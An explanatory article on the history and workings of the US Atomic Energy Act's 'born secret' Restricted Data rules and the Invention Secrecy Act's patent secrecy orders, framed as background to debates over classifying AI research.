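# Nuclear and invention secrecy laws of the 1940s: why they lasted, and whether they are a model for AI research

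## What emergency produced these secrecy laws?

Two American laws give the federal government power over technical information that private citizens produce. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, makes most information about nuclear weapons and the materials for them secret from the moment anyone works it out. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which President Harry Truman actually signed on 1 February 1952, lets the government withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. Both laws remain in force, and both come up today in arguments over whether the United States should classify AI research.

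These laws came out of the Second World War and then the Cold War, which began before officials had finished dismantling the wartime rules. The power to keep inventions secret had a forerunner in the First World War and returned as a wartime measure in the 1940s, and the Invention Secrecy Act made it permanent. Congress made the power to keep nuclear information secret permanent from the start, creating it in the first year of peace to continue the secrecy of the project that had built the atomic bomb.

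### Classification, patents and prior restraint

Most official secrets in the United States are secret because an official decided to classify them. The president sets the rules for these decisions in an executive order, a directive to the executive branch that needs no vote in Congress. Officials authorized under the order can classify information if they judge that disclosing it would harm national security. Presidents can rewrite the rules whenever they like, as Truman did in 1951, Eisenhower in 1953, Nixon in 1972 and Carter in 1978. The orders also have limited reach. Carter's, for example, barred officials from classifying private research that drew on no classified information unless the government first acquired a proprietary interest in it.

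By contrast, only Congress can repeal a secrecy statute, and Congress can apply one to people who have never worked for the government or seen a classified document. In *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Quist counts the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes that set up a program to restrict information. That is slightly too strong, since the patent secrecy laws also restrict information, but they do so one invention at a time, while the nuclear law covers a whole subject.

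A patent gives an inventor an exclusive right to an invention for a fixed term (17 years at the time) in return for a description that lets anyone use it once the term runs out. The Patent Office keeps an application confidential until the patent issues, and then the description is public. For a military invention, publishing the description can be worse than losing the thing itself. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a House Committee on Government Operations report on both powers, describes a copper-based paint that let Navy ships stay at sea for 18 months during the war, when they had previously needed to dock every six months or so. The Navy's patent counsel told Congress in 1950 that he could hand anyone a barrel of the paint and defy him to copy it within a reasonable time, but that the patent application was "a book which tells the complete story."

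Both secrecy laws impose prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before publication, and lawyers have doubted them ever since for that reason. American courts presume such bans unconstitutional and treat them with more suspicion than punishment after publication. A ban forces the public to take the danger on trust, whereas people can read the words and judge the danger themselves if the government prosecutes someone after publication.

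### Patent secrecy in two world wars

Congress first allowed patent secrecy on 6 October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. The Commissioner of Patents could order an inventor to keep an invention secret, and withhold the patent, if publication might endanger public safety or defence, assist the enemy or hamper the war effort. He could use this power only while the country was at war, and could withhold a patent only until the war ended.

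On 1 July 1940, with Germany in control of most of western Europe and the United States still neutral, Congress removed the requirement that the country be at war before a patent could be withheld. The grounds were still harm to public safety or defence, but the Commissioner could now withhold a patent for as long as he thought the national interest required. Individual orders therefore had no end date, although Congress had granted the power itself for only two years. In June 1942 it extended the power for the duration of the war.

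Officials also noticed within months that the 1940 law had a gap. An inventor could file for a patent abroad, or post a description overseas, before any secrecy order arrived. In January 1941 Attorney General Robert Jackson called for action to protect American industrial secrets, and in February a draft agenda for a patent subcommittee listed the ways around the law. Its unnamed writer worried that controlling the export of published technical information might look like indirect control of the press, and concluded that only complete censorship would come close to stopping the flow. Congress took a narrower step in August 1941, with an amendment that required a licence before anyone could file abroad for a patent on an American invention. It also set a penalty of up to two years in prison or a $10,000 fine, or both, for knowingly breaching a secrecy order.

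The Commissioner relied on a new Army and Navy Patent Advisory Board, which drew on more than 300 technical staff from the two services, to decide which applications needed secrecy. At first he thought the board recommended secrecy too rarely, and in October 1941 he said that an expert with the slightest doubt should choose secrecy. An Army lawyer agreed, writing that one patent issued by mistake could do more harm than a hundred applications held back needlessly. After Pearl Harbor, this preference for secrecy became policy. Secrecy orders covered radar, torpedoes and code machines, but also petroleum, synthetic rubber and nylon (once the services wanted it for parachutes). In 1944 the Assistant Commissioner admitted that many orders covered inventions that did not look patentable.

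The number of secrecy orders in force rose from 727 in mid-December 1941 to 8,293 at the end of 1944. Two counts of the total issued during the war are close enough to trust the order of magnitude. The Secretary of Commerce put it at over 12,000 in September 1945. The economist Daniel Gross found more than 11,000 for 1940 to 1945, in a study discussed in *Secret Patents Filed in 1945 Were Cited 15 Percent More* (2019), a note from the Washington think tank ITIF.

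The government quickly lifted most of the secrecy orders. The Secretary of Commerce pointed out that most of them covered inventions with commercial uses, and on 30 August 1945 the defence agencies agreed unanimously to a general release in 90 days. Any agency that wanted to keep an application secret had to say so before then. The War Production Board, which had sponsored well over a thousand orders, gave up its orders on all but two subjects, a jet motor and a uranium power generator. The release took effect on 30 November 1945 and lifted 6,575 orders, leaving 799 in force at the end of the year.

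The House Committee on Government Operations took the figure of 6,575 from the board's own Army history. The committee also found a handwritten Patent Office note that gives 8,764 rescissions for July through December 1945. The two numbers cover different periods, but because only 8,152 orders were in force in June, they fit together only if the office also issued about 1,400 new orders in those six months. Either way, officials cut the number of orders in force by about nine-tenths.

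### The bomb and the Atomic Energy Act

Nuclear secrecy began with scientists, who agreed among themselves in 1940 to hold back papers on fission. The government took it over with the Manhattan Project, the Army's program to build an atomic bomb. The project's best-known rule was compartmentalisation, under which people learned only what they needed for their own task. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was famous for enforcing the rule, but Quist traces it to the civilian scientists of the National Defense Research Committee, who adopted it in 1940 to persuade the military that academics could keep a secret. Under the Army, the rules bound large numbers of people in private companies and universities for the first time. Richard Hewlett, chief historian of the Department of Energy, wrote in a study for the House Committee on Government Operations that barely twenty officials had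 formal access to information from every part of the project, and that even its existence was secret.

After Hiroshima, the public wanted "the secret of the bomb" protected. Manhattan Project scientists thought this naive because there was no single secret to protect, though many of them wanted strict international control of the technology. The War Department's draft legislation and its handling of the laboratories also alarmed them, because both suggested that wartime controls on research would continue. The physicist Enrico Fermi warned that the United States would lose its scientific lead unless research was free.

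The first version of the bill that became law leaned toward the scientists' position. Senator Brien McMahon introduced it on 20 December 1945. Its section on the "Dissemination of Information" would have let basic scientific findings circulate freely. A new civilian commission could have restricted "related technical information", roughly the processes for putting the findings to use, but only within the limits of the Espionage Act, the existing law against passing defence secrets.

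Over almost four months of hearings, McMahon's committee moved away from this. In January and February 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. Secretary of War Robert Patterson then told the senators that the Espionage Act did not clearly cover someone who passed on military information by word of mouth without subversive intent, and did not cover information that private persons discovered for themselves. The second gap matters most for later arguments, since it is why the law reaches people outside government. The committee also decided that it could not draw a workable line between science and technique, so it dropped the distinction and renamed the section "Control of Information". It created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing the fissionable material for them, and on using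 that material for power, except what the commission chose to release.

Even this was too liberal for many in the House, where opponents called the bill a plot to give the secret to the Soviet Union. They tried to require a unanimous vote of the commission before it could release anything, and to hand the Manhattan Project back to the military for five more years. McMahon's side defeated most of these amendments, usually narrowly, and the bill survived one crucial motion by nine votes. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The act moved control of atomic energy from the Army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission, as the scientists had wanted, but it kept most of the secrecy they had opposed.

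Lawmakers warned that espionage and careless disclosure would help another country, above all the Soviet Union, to build the bomb. The Restricted Data provisions had no end date, which is odd because McMahon's own committee did not expect the secrets to last. In its report, the committee described them as "secrets of nature" that other nations would discover, and said that the protection from withholding them "grows weaker day by day."

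By 1954 other nations had discovered atomic secrets that the 1946 Act was meant to protect, and American companies wanted to build reactors. That February President Eisenhower asked Congress to revise the law, which he said rested on an American monopoly that no longer existed. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave companies a route to Restricted Data if they accepted the Atomic Energy Commission's security rules. It also made information easier to release. The 1946 Act had let the commission release only what it could publish without "adversely affecting" defence and security, but the new test was "undue risk", which left more room for judgment. Congress also let the commission and the Defense Department move information on the military use of weapons out of Restricted Data, so that soldiers with ordinary clearances could see it. Officials came to call this category Formerly Restricted Data,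 which is misleading because the information is still classified.

The definition of Restricted Data hardly changed, except that the new text expressly included weapon design. The text again set no end date, though its general ban on exchanging Restricted Data with other nations, except under approved agreements, would last only until effective international safeguards against destructive use existed.

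### Permanent patent secrecy

The patent secrecy power, meanwhile, survived only because the United States had not formally ended its wars with Germany and Japan. Fighting had stopped in 1945, but the wartime statute still applied. The number of secrecy orders rose again, to 1,140 within a year of the general release, and in September 1948 the patent board revived the wartime practice of giving the Patent Office lists of sensitive subjects to watch for.

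In 1980, staff of the House Committee on Government Operations went through the Patent Office's files and found that 3,435 secrecy orders had been in force on 31 July 1951, more than four times as many as at the end of 1945. The usual figure for 1951, nearly 2,400, comes from an Army witness who told a House hearing that August that there were "approximately 2,395". A Patent Office witness at the same hearing guessed some 3,000. The 1980 count is the best to use because it is the only one of the three based on a check of the office's own records.

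The Defense Department had wanted a permanent law since about 1946, and the matter became urgent in the autumn of 1949. Truman announced on 23 September that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, and three weeks later a board gave peacetime patent secrecy top priority in a memorandum. The board also admitted a weakness that opponents might use, which was that the government was keeping some American applications secret even though foreign patents on the same inventions had already been published.

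Marx Leva, an Assistant Secretary of Defense, set out the department's case in a letter forwarding its draft bill for 1951. He wrote that the temporary wartime law would lapse with the formal end of the Second World War, leaving almost unrestricted access to patented technical advances. The danger was now the expiry of the old law, unlike in 1917 or even 1946, and nobody had to point to an enemy who was about to exploit a particular invention. The draft repealed the acts of 1917 to 1942, left the Atomic Energy Act alone, and limited each peacetime secrecy order to one year, with renewal if the agency decided the national interest still required it. It also widened compensation, so that inventors could claim for damage from the order itself as well as for government use of the invention.

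The one-year limit on secrecy orders was the main dispute at the hearing on 21 August 1951. M. O. Hayes, a Navy patent lawyer who had served on the wartime board, wanted to remove it. He said that reviewing three thousand orders a year would mean ten reviews every working day, and that the board had tried annual review during the war and found it impossible. The American Patent Law Association supported the bill but insisted on the limit, and its witness called peacetime secrecy orders "a drastic thing". Representative Edwin Willis, who also supported the bill, brought up the Navy's paint and said that members had something like atomic energy in mind when they thought of secret inventions, but the bill went much further than that.

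The limit remained, with an exception that the subcommittee had added to the Defense Department's draft. Any order in force during a national emergency declared by the president would last until six months after the emergency ended, with no annual review. Truman had declared such an emergency in December 1950, during the Korean War. The subcommittee's counsel acknowledged that the yearly review would therefore not apply "for quite some time to come" and suggested that Congress could revisit the provision later.

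The House passed the bill without debate on 4 October 1951, and the Senate passed it on 20 October without a recorded vote. The 1951 House report argued that people develop inventions useful in war during peacetime, and that disclosing them then does the same damage. The House Committee on Government Operations was therefore a little unfair when it later found that Congress had never set down a rationale for patent secrecy in peacetime. But Congress did not say which inventions this rationale covered or when it would stop applying. The Act had no end date, and individual orders had none while the emergency lasted.

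Five days after Truman signed the Invention Secrecy Act, the patent board met to work out whether it would have to review its existing secrecy orders within the year. One of its members had asked the subcommittee the same question the previous August. The answer was that the emergency declared in 1950 counted as a national emergency under the Act, so the orders did not need review within the year.

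## How does nuclear information become secret without anyone classifying it?

The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear information secret if it fits the definition of Restricted Data, so nobody has to classify it. The definition covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy. Special nuclear material is chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb as well as a reactor. The definition's only exception is data that the government has declassified or removed from the category under section 142.

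Because of that exception, any fact about the listed subjects is secret from birth and stays secret until an official releases it. Ordinary classified information, which the rules call national security information, becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The definition covers even facts that nobody has discovered yet, since nobody can have released them. It applies no matter who discovers the fact or who pays for the work.

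The phrase "born secret" does not appear in the Act. Quist points out that the Act never even describes Restricted Data as classified, and that readers infer this from the procedure for declassifying it. Senator McMahon presented the arrangement as a limit on officials. He said Congress had drawn the boundary itself, so the commission's power to release information "can only reduce" the scope of the crime. That protected against officials inventing new secrets, but the boundary Congress drew was very wide.

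The 1954 rewrite kept this structure. Congress added "design" to the definition and replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material" and "power" with "energy". Its change to the release test mattered more. Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, reports that the commission's second Director of Classification found the 1946 test hard to meet because almost any technical information might help an adversary in some way. The new "undue risk" test let officials accept a small risk in return for a benefit. Congress also ordered a continuous review of Restricted Data and added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for letting information circulate.

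The Act still gives these powers to "the Commission", but Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, and the Department of Energy has held the power over Restricted Data since 1977. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the Department's notice introducing the current rules, describes this authority as government-wide, so the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have to follow the Department's rules when they hold Restricted Data. Those rules are Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The text as of July 2026 is in the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, the government's online copy.

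### One item, from creation to release

Suppose an engineer works out a better way to build a component of a uranium-enrichment plant. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that fissions most readily, so the idea concerns the production of special nuclear material. It therefore falls within the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data, whether the engineer works at a weapons laboratory or in a garage. The Act does not forbid anyone to have such an idea, as Quist notes, but it does forbid passing the idea to anyone not authorized to receive it. In principle, an inventor without a security clearance could lose the right to keep their own notes.

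The Department presumes that new information within the definition is Restricted Data until the director of its Office of Classification makes an "initial determination". The director starts from two lists. Six areas are generally secret, including detailed weapon designs, weaknesses of American weapons that an enemy could exploit, and details of the critical steps in producing nuclear material. Fourteen areas are generally open, including basic science, civilian power reactors, and general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material. The engineer's idea would probably fall on the secret list, because it is a detail of a production process and the open category for civilian reactors excludes enrichment technology.

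The director then weighs seven criteria. Four favour secrecy: whether publication would help an adversary defeat American weapons, help another country build its own, help terrorists, or harm foreign relations. Three favour release: whether the information is so widely known that classifying it would discredit the system, whether publication would benefit the public, and whether publication would make a government programme cheaper or more acceptable. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify the information. Officials also may not use the Restricted Data label to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment, hold back a competitor, or withhold information that concerns only health, safety or the environment.

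This looks a lot like ordinary classification, and Quist argues that it fits the Act badly. He was writing about the 1998 rules, the first the Department or its predecessors had codified on the subject. The rule about significant doubt implied that officials could choose whether to classify nuclear information, when the Act had already classified it. In his view, officials can only decide whether information falls within the definition and, if so, whether to release it. He doubted that the Act let them release it merely because they were unsure.

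The current rules have the same problem. To count as Restricted Data, new information must fall within the definition, and its unauthorized release must reasonably be expected to cause undue risk. The Act's definition has no such condition, and officials consider risk only when deciding whether to release information. One way to reconcile the two is to treat a finding of no undue risk as an immediate declassification. Under either reading, the engineer has to stay silent until the director decides, and this wait is the main practical difference between Restricted Data and ordinary secrets.

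Most documents never reach the director. Trained government and contractor staff called derivative classifiers check each document against a classification guide, which states which facts on a subject are secret and how secret they are. If no guide covers the document, it goes to the director, who has 30 days to find out whether existing guidance applies and 90 days to report a new determination. Until then, everyone must protect the document as at least Secret.

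An outsider cannot make this check, because some guides are themselves classified and agencies must limit even the unclassified ones to people who need them for their work. Yet the rules, as written, apply to anyone who generates information that could be Restricted Data, and anyone who wants to publish such information must have the Department review it first. A private author must therefore guess whether the work might be secret before knowing whether to ask. The guess is harder because classifiers can restrict a combination of unclassified facts if it reveals something secret, and can restrict a large compilation if its selection or completeness adds enough value.

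Once the Department has decided that information is Restricted Data, it assigns one of three levels. The information is Confidential if disclosure would pose undue risk, Secret if disclosure would do serious damage, and Top Secret if it is vital and disclosure would do exceptionally grave damage. People need both a clearance and a reason to see the information. After the 1954 Act, to make it easier for companies to take part, the Atomic Energy Commission created a limited "L" clearance for Confidential atomic information and kept the fuller "Q" clearance for the rest. Each document has a warning on its front page that disclosure can bring administrative and criminal sanctions.

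Anyone who discloses Restricted Data to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can receive life in prison. The 1946 Act also allowed the death penalty, which Congress removed in 1969. Someone who discloses the data with only reason to believe it will be used that way faces up to ten years. The Attorney General can also ask a federal court for an injunction against someone who is about to break the law, which is a form of prior restraint. Quist counts only one lawsuit against a private party who refused to comply, the 1979 case against *The Progressive* magazine over an article on the hydrogen bomb.

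Restricted Data remains classified even if someone publishes it without permission, although the Department of Energy will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. People with clearances may not comment on whether the published material is accurate or secret, because the Department believes that a comment from someone who knows would confirm the information and could do more harm than the leak. This makes sense for a vague rumour about a weapon design, but it also prevents the people best able to correct a false claim from doing so in public.

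The secrecy does not expire either. Officials normally set a date or event on which national security information becomes public, but under the Department's rules neither Restricted Data nor a document containing it can have one. An authorized official must act to release it. The Department reviews its classification guides at least every five years, and members of the public can propose a release or request a particular document. Someone whose document request is refused can appeal within the Department, but the interagency panel that hears appeals over national security information has no power over Restricted Data. The Department does not accept declassification requests for technical weapon-design documents that contain only Restricted Data.

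The Director of Environment, Health, Safety and Security, who is senior to the director who classifies new information, decides whether to release it. This official uses the same seven criteria to judge whether publication would pose undue risk. If the engineer's component passes, it leaves the category, and anyone can publish it. The Department can still classify a new discovery in an area that it has already declassified, unless the discovery has spread widely in published work. Quist thought this power notable when it appeared in the 1998 rules, because people had previously understood the Act to mean that declassified information could not become secret again.

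The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have ended these procedures, which are in Part 1045 of its regulations, after five years unless the Secretary of Energy extended them. The Department issued the rule on 29 May under an executive order that told energy agencies to put expiry dates in their regulations. It withdrew the rule on 9 July after adverse comments, but Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) notes that an identical proposal was still pending. If Part 1045 expired, Restricted Data would stay secret because the Act would still define it, but the procedures that limit officials would be gone, including the rule about significant doubt and the requirement to consider the public benefit of publication. An expiry date in the regulations but not in the Act could therefore make the secrecy harder to challenge.

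### Private research and the SILEX case

The Department of Energy's rules have a separate procedure for information that the government does not own or control and did not pay for. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify such information as Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The Department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily record of official actions. The notice does not have to reveal anything about the information, and it must protect the private party's interests as well as national security.

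The Department first used this procedure on 26 June 2001, for SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a laser enrichment process developed by the Australian company Silex Systems. The Secretary determined that certain privately generated information about SILEX was Restricted Data. Ordinary enrichment plants separate isotopes by their small difference in mass. Laser enrichment instead relies on different isotopes absorbing slightly different colours of light, so a finely tuned laser can excite one and not the other. Laser enrichment can produce fuel for reactors or for weapons, so the definition easily covered this case, even though the developers were pursuing a commercial technology.

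Quist calls the classification of SILEX the first "under this regulation", but the regulation dated only from 1998. The claim, sometimes made, that SILEX is the only private technology the government has classified in this way is too strong. In the mid to late 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission asked four companies to stop private research on enrichment by gas centrifuge, a machine that separates isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and all four complied. They had begun the research with the commission's permission and under access permits, which let private firms see Restricted Data. The question came up again in the late 1960s and early 1970s, over a private company's work on controlled fusion.

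The centrifuge companies are in one respect a weaker example of private secrecy than SILEX, because their access permits had already brought them inside the government's system. But they are a stronger example in that the commission ended whole research programmes, whereas the Secretary's determination on SILEX covered only certain information, and the process could still be developed under security rules.

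Officials in the 1960s did not have to sign a formal determination, because under the born-secret doctrine the centrifuge research was Restricted Data as soon as someone did it. The 1998 rules added a signature and a public notice, so the public can see when the government has acted against private research. They do not settle whether private information is secret before the Secretary signs. On a strict reading of the Act it is, and the Secretary only confirms it. But the rules refer to the Department classifying the information, which suggests that the signature makes it secret. A company that published before the signature would have good reason to want a court to choose the second reading, because under the first it would have published Restricted Data.

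### Moving information between categories

Information can leave Restricted Data without becoming public. In 1948, soldiers had to know how to store and use atomic weapons but had only military clearances, so the commission approved a plan to let them see "Type B" Restricted Data. This dealt mainly with using weapons and left out how to design or build them. The 1954 Act put a similar arrangement into law as the category now called Formerly Restricted Data.

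To move information from the Restricted Data category to the ordinary system for defence secrets, the Departments of Energy and Defense must agree that it relates primarily to the military use of nuclear weapons and that the ordinary system can protect it. Examples include the yields of weapons, the number in the stockpile, and where the military deploys them. Section 142, as it appears in the U.S. Code, still forbids sharing this information with other countries except under the same kind of agreement that the Act requires for Restricted Data.

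Moving information from Restricted Data to Formerly Restricted Data makes it easier to use inside the government but can make it harder to release. The Department of Energy can declassify most Restricted Data on its own, but the Departments of Energy and Defense must agree to declassify Formerly Restricted Data. If they disagree, the president decides. The legal test for Formerly Restricted Data is "unreasonable risk" instead of "undue risk", although the Department of Energy's rules tell officials to weigh the same seven criteria for both.

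"All data" in the definition includes data about other countries' weapons and reactors, so an American spy's report on a foreign enrichment plant could be Restricted Data. That would make it hard for analysts without atomic energy clearances to work on it. The 1954 Act therefore let the commission and the Director of Central Intelligence, whose role here now belongs to the Director of National Intelligence, move such information out of the category. Information moved this way is now called Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information. It excludes information about the British and Canadian programmes, as well as American secrets that the United States has shared with other countries. Once the Department releases comparable American information, the foreign information is no longer treated as transclassified.

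| Category | How information enters it | Who can release it | Test for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Falls within the Act's definition | Department of Energy | No undue risk |
| Formerly Restricted Data | Energy and Defense agree to move it | Energy and Defense together, or the president if they disagree | No unreasonable risk |
| Foreign nuclear information | Energy and the Director of National Intelligence agree to move it | Department of Energy | No undue risk |
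| National security information | An official classifies it under an executive order | An authorized official, or automatically on a set date or event | No longer meets the order's standard for secrecy |

The 1954 Act required the commission to remove information from Restricted Data when the conditions applied, but gave it no power to put the information back if they stopped applying. In 2012 the Department of Energy asked Congress for that power, because a fact about how the military uses a weapon can also reveal something about how the weapon works. If the military no longer needed the fact, it would still fall under the looser rules for ordinary defence secrets.

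Congress has since changed the law. Section 142 now lets the Department of Energy return information about the design of nuclear weapons to Restricted Data if the Department of Defense agrees that three conditions hold. The need that caused the information's removal must have ended or diminished, Restricted Data must be the more appropriate protection, and the return must be in the interest of national security. Part 1045 repeats those conditions but omits the limit to weapon design. That limit should still apply, since a regulation cannot give the Department of Energy more power than the Act does.

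Congress set no such limit for foreign nuclear information. The text reproduced in Congress.wiki's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* lets the Department and the Director of National Intelligence restore any information that they moved out of the category, under the same three conditions. Both powers cover only information that moved from one form of secrecy to another, not information that the government has declassified outright, so critics would be wrong to describe the change as a power to make public information secret again.

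### How much has the government released?

The first releases of nuclear information came before the Restricted Data category existed. Quist describes the bombing of Hiroshima as the first declassification, because it showed the world that a uranium bomb worked, and the bombing of Nagasaki as the second, because it showed the same for plutonium. The third was the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth, which the government published on 11 August 1945, two days after the Nagasaki bombing.

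General Groves had Smyth and the physicist Richard Tolman write rules for what the report could include. Each piece of information had to be important for understanding the project or useful to scientists. It also had to be something competent scientists already knew, or could work out from what they knew and from the fact that the bomb had worked. Finally, it had to have no real bearing on making bombs, or be something a team of 15 with no more than five senior members could find within a year in a good college laboratory. The report left out how to build a bomb.

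In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman for a general policy on releasing information. Tolman's committee of seven scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, did not believe that concealing scientific information could contribute to American security in the long term. Close control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, they wrote, but it would weaken the country disastrously in perhaps twenty. They listed eight reasons for releasing information, most of them about the progress of science and technology, and three for withholding it: harm to military security, to the American position in international talks, and to the government's patents.

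The committee considered adding that officials should release information they could not keep secret, but decided against it. It did accept, as reasons for release, that information was already widely known or that others could obtain it by theory or simple experiments. The distinction was sensible, since a secret that is bound to come out in five years can still be worth keeping for four. But it left officials without a rule for secrets with a short useful life, and McMahon's committee thought most nuclear secrets were of this kind.

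President Truman approved the policy, and the first declassification guide appeared on 30 March 1946, four months before he signed the Atomic Energy Act. Tolman's committee had advised against circulating the whole guide, because a complete list of what was secret would reveal the shape of the project. Reviewers received only the parts for their own fields. A document needed approval from the director of the responsible organization and from a scientist who knew the subject, and then from the project's declassification officer. At first the Army refused to release anything the guide did not list as open, until scientists complained that this left no room for their judgment.

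By August 1946 the four scientists serving as senior reviewers were telling Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept" secret, and that trying to do so even for a year or two was bad for the country. The Army had declassified about 500 documents by the end of the year. In 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission kept the policy and used about 120 scientists and engineers as reviewers, who recommended releasing more than 1,000 of the roughly 1,200 documents they examined. These were only the documents that reached reviewers in one year, so the figures don't show what share of all the project's secrets was fit to release. In 1948 the commission let laboratory directors release reports in certain fields without sending them to its declassification staff, if the directors found no Restricted Data in them.

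Counts of documents are a poor measure of how much became public, because one document can contain hundreds of facts and a thousand documents can repeat the same one. Section 142 is about releasing information, and a decision that one fact is no longer secret can affect every document that mentions it. The Department's published list of its declassification decisions since 1946, including those from the openness drive of the 1990s, is a better guide to what the public may know. But the number of decisions on the list is not very informative either, since one may open a whole field of reactor technology while another may only allow officials to confirm a single sentence about weapons that physicists had taken for granted for years.

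Nobody can calculate what fraction of Restricted Data the government has released, because nobody knows how much exists. The category includes facts in private notebooks that no official has seen, and facts that people in several places have worked out independently. Agencies can count the documents they have marked, but unmarked documents can also contain Restricted Data, and reviewers of old files still find it in papers with the wrong markings. The Federal Register notices show how often the Department has formally classified private research since 1998, but not how often someone abandoned a project or withheld an article for fear that the work was already secret.

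## How does the government keep a patent application secret, and for how long?

The Invention Secrecy Act covers an invention only after someone applies for a patent on it. An inventor who instead publishes the idea in a journal or keeps it as a trade secret is never subject to the Act, whereas nuclear information is secret from the moment it is created. Even after applying, the inventor can talk about the invention freely until an official issues a secrecy order.

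The Act is now sections 181 to 188 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code. Congress has changed little of substance since 1952, apart from an amendment that took effect in November 2000. The Patent Office now publishes most applications 18 months after filing, and the amendment lets officials block that publication as well as the patent.

### How officials pick out an application

Patent Office staff with security clearances screen every application. In 1980 about 30 professionals and 20 clerks did this in a unit known informally as "the secret group". They compared each application with lists of sensitive subjects from the Defense Department, the Department of Energy and NASA. When an application matched, they showed it to the agency concerned, and each official who saw it had to sign and date a record.

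In fiscal year 1979 the office received 107,409 applications, made 4,829 available to the defence agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders, according to testimony before the House Committee on Government Operations. Government agencies or their contractors had marked 200 of the 243 applications as classified before filing them. Screening therefore led to secrecy orders on 43 unmarked applications, fewer than one in a hundred of those the agencies examined.

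The patent office now receives about 600,000 applications a year. A lawsuit over whether patent examiners could keep their union produced a rare description of its secrecy work. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports that Robert Stoll, a former Commissioner of Patents, declared that the work involves "only a few dozen" of some 10,000 employees. The article puts the number of secrecy orders at about 50 a year, which is close to the 45 issued in fiscal year 2020 but far below the 356 issued in 2024.

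Examiners work from the Patent Security Category Review List, which is classified. The last edition that the public can read in any detail dates from 1971. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, a law student's article on private inventors, gives examples from it. They include chemical warfare agents, self-sealing aircraft fuel tanks and noise devices for psychological warfare, but also solar photovoltaic generators and inflatable boats. One broad entry covered any weapons system with components that "would bring about a unique result or results". When the government released the 2009 edition, it blacked out everything except group headings such as "Vehicles" and "Power Supply". These headings match those of 1971, so the broad fields have apparently stayed the same, but the public can't tell whether solar generators are still on the list.

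Private inventors get little other warning. The application form has a box about secrecy orders, but the regulation it cites only repeats that the invention must be detrimental to national security and gives no examples. Nestor argues that the government could publish at least the general entries. Britain, which has a reciprocal arrangement on patent secrecy with the United States, released its own list from 2008 with few redactions, down to items such as "amphibious equipment". The usual reply is that an adversary can piece harmless details together into a harmful picture. This has some force for the newest entries, which could show where the military sees promise or weakness, but much less for an entry such as inflatable boats. The British comparison, however, assumes that the two lists are alike, which outsiders cannot check.

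An inventor can also avoid a secrecy order by publishing before applying. American law allows a patent application up to a year after the inventor's own disclosure, and officials are unlikely to order secrecy for an invention that is already public. Nestor thinks the America Invents Act, whose patent rules took effect in 2013, made this more common, because it widened the exceptions for early disclosure and let an inventor's publication protect against a rival's later publication. The effect is probably modest for companies that want foreign patents, because many other countries are much stricter about disclosure before filing.

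### Who decides

The procedure depends on whether the government has a "property interest" in the invention. If it does, the Commissioner of Patents must issue a secrecy order whenever the head of the interested agency believes that publication *might* harm national security.

If the government has no such interest but the Commissioner thinks publication might be detrimental, the Commissioner opens the application to the Department of Energy (in place of the Atomic Energy Commission), the Defense Department and any other department that the president has designated a defence agency, such as Homeland Security since 2003. If one of them concludes that publication *would* be detrimental, the Commissioner must issue the order.

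The change from "might" to "would" gives private inventors only a little protection, because both standards depend on an official's opinion, which the Commissioner cannot overrule. The House committee found in 1980 that the Patent Office could do little more than point out that an invention was already public. It also thought the standard was looser than the one for ordinary classified information, which at the time required that an official could reasonably expect damage. It asked Congress to consider adopting a more demonstrable standard and letting the Commissioner refuse a request, but the law still includes neither change.

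The Act refers to the heads of agencies, but they had long since delegated these decisions. The committee asked for someone from the Office of the Secretary of Defense to lead the Pentagon's witnesses, but nobody from that office came. Admiral Bobby Inman, then director of the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes, told the committee that one of his agency's cryptography orders in 1978 came about because "a middle level employee could say no."

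Nobody has settled what counts as a property interest. Ownership counts, and the 1951 House report on the bill included some lesser interests, such as a share held through one of several joint inventors. That year Roland Anderson, head of the Atomic Energy Commission's patent branch, asked whether a non-exclusive right under a research contract counted. He was told that the committee's report would explain this, but it did not.

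The government pays for so much research that it matters who holds the property interest in an invention. If an agency holds it, only that agency may ask for a secrecy order. The committee found that officials were nevertheless showing applications to the military when the interest belonged to the National Science Foundation, a civilian funder of basic research. It considered this contrary to the plain meaning of the Act. On its reading, a professor with a civilian grant should have to deal only with the civilian agency, which has less reason to want secrecy.

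### What an order forbids

A secrecy order covers the substance of the invention as well as the wording of the application. The inventor needs permission to disclose the invention to anyone who did not already know about it. The Patent Office holds that this restriction continues even if the inventor abandons the application.

The Patent Office's notice *Secrecy and License To Export* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. A Type 1 order allows wide use of the technical information but forbids any disclosure that would be an unlawful export, and it lets the inventor file for patents in certain countries, including Britain. Under a Type 2 order, everyone must treat the application like other classified material. A Type 3, or general, order is for cases that fit neither type.

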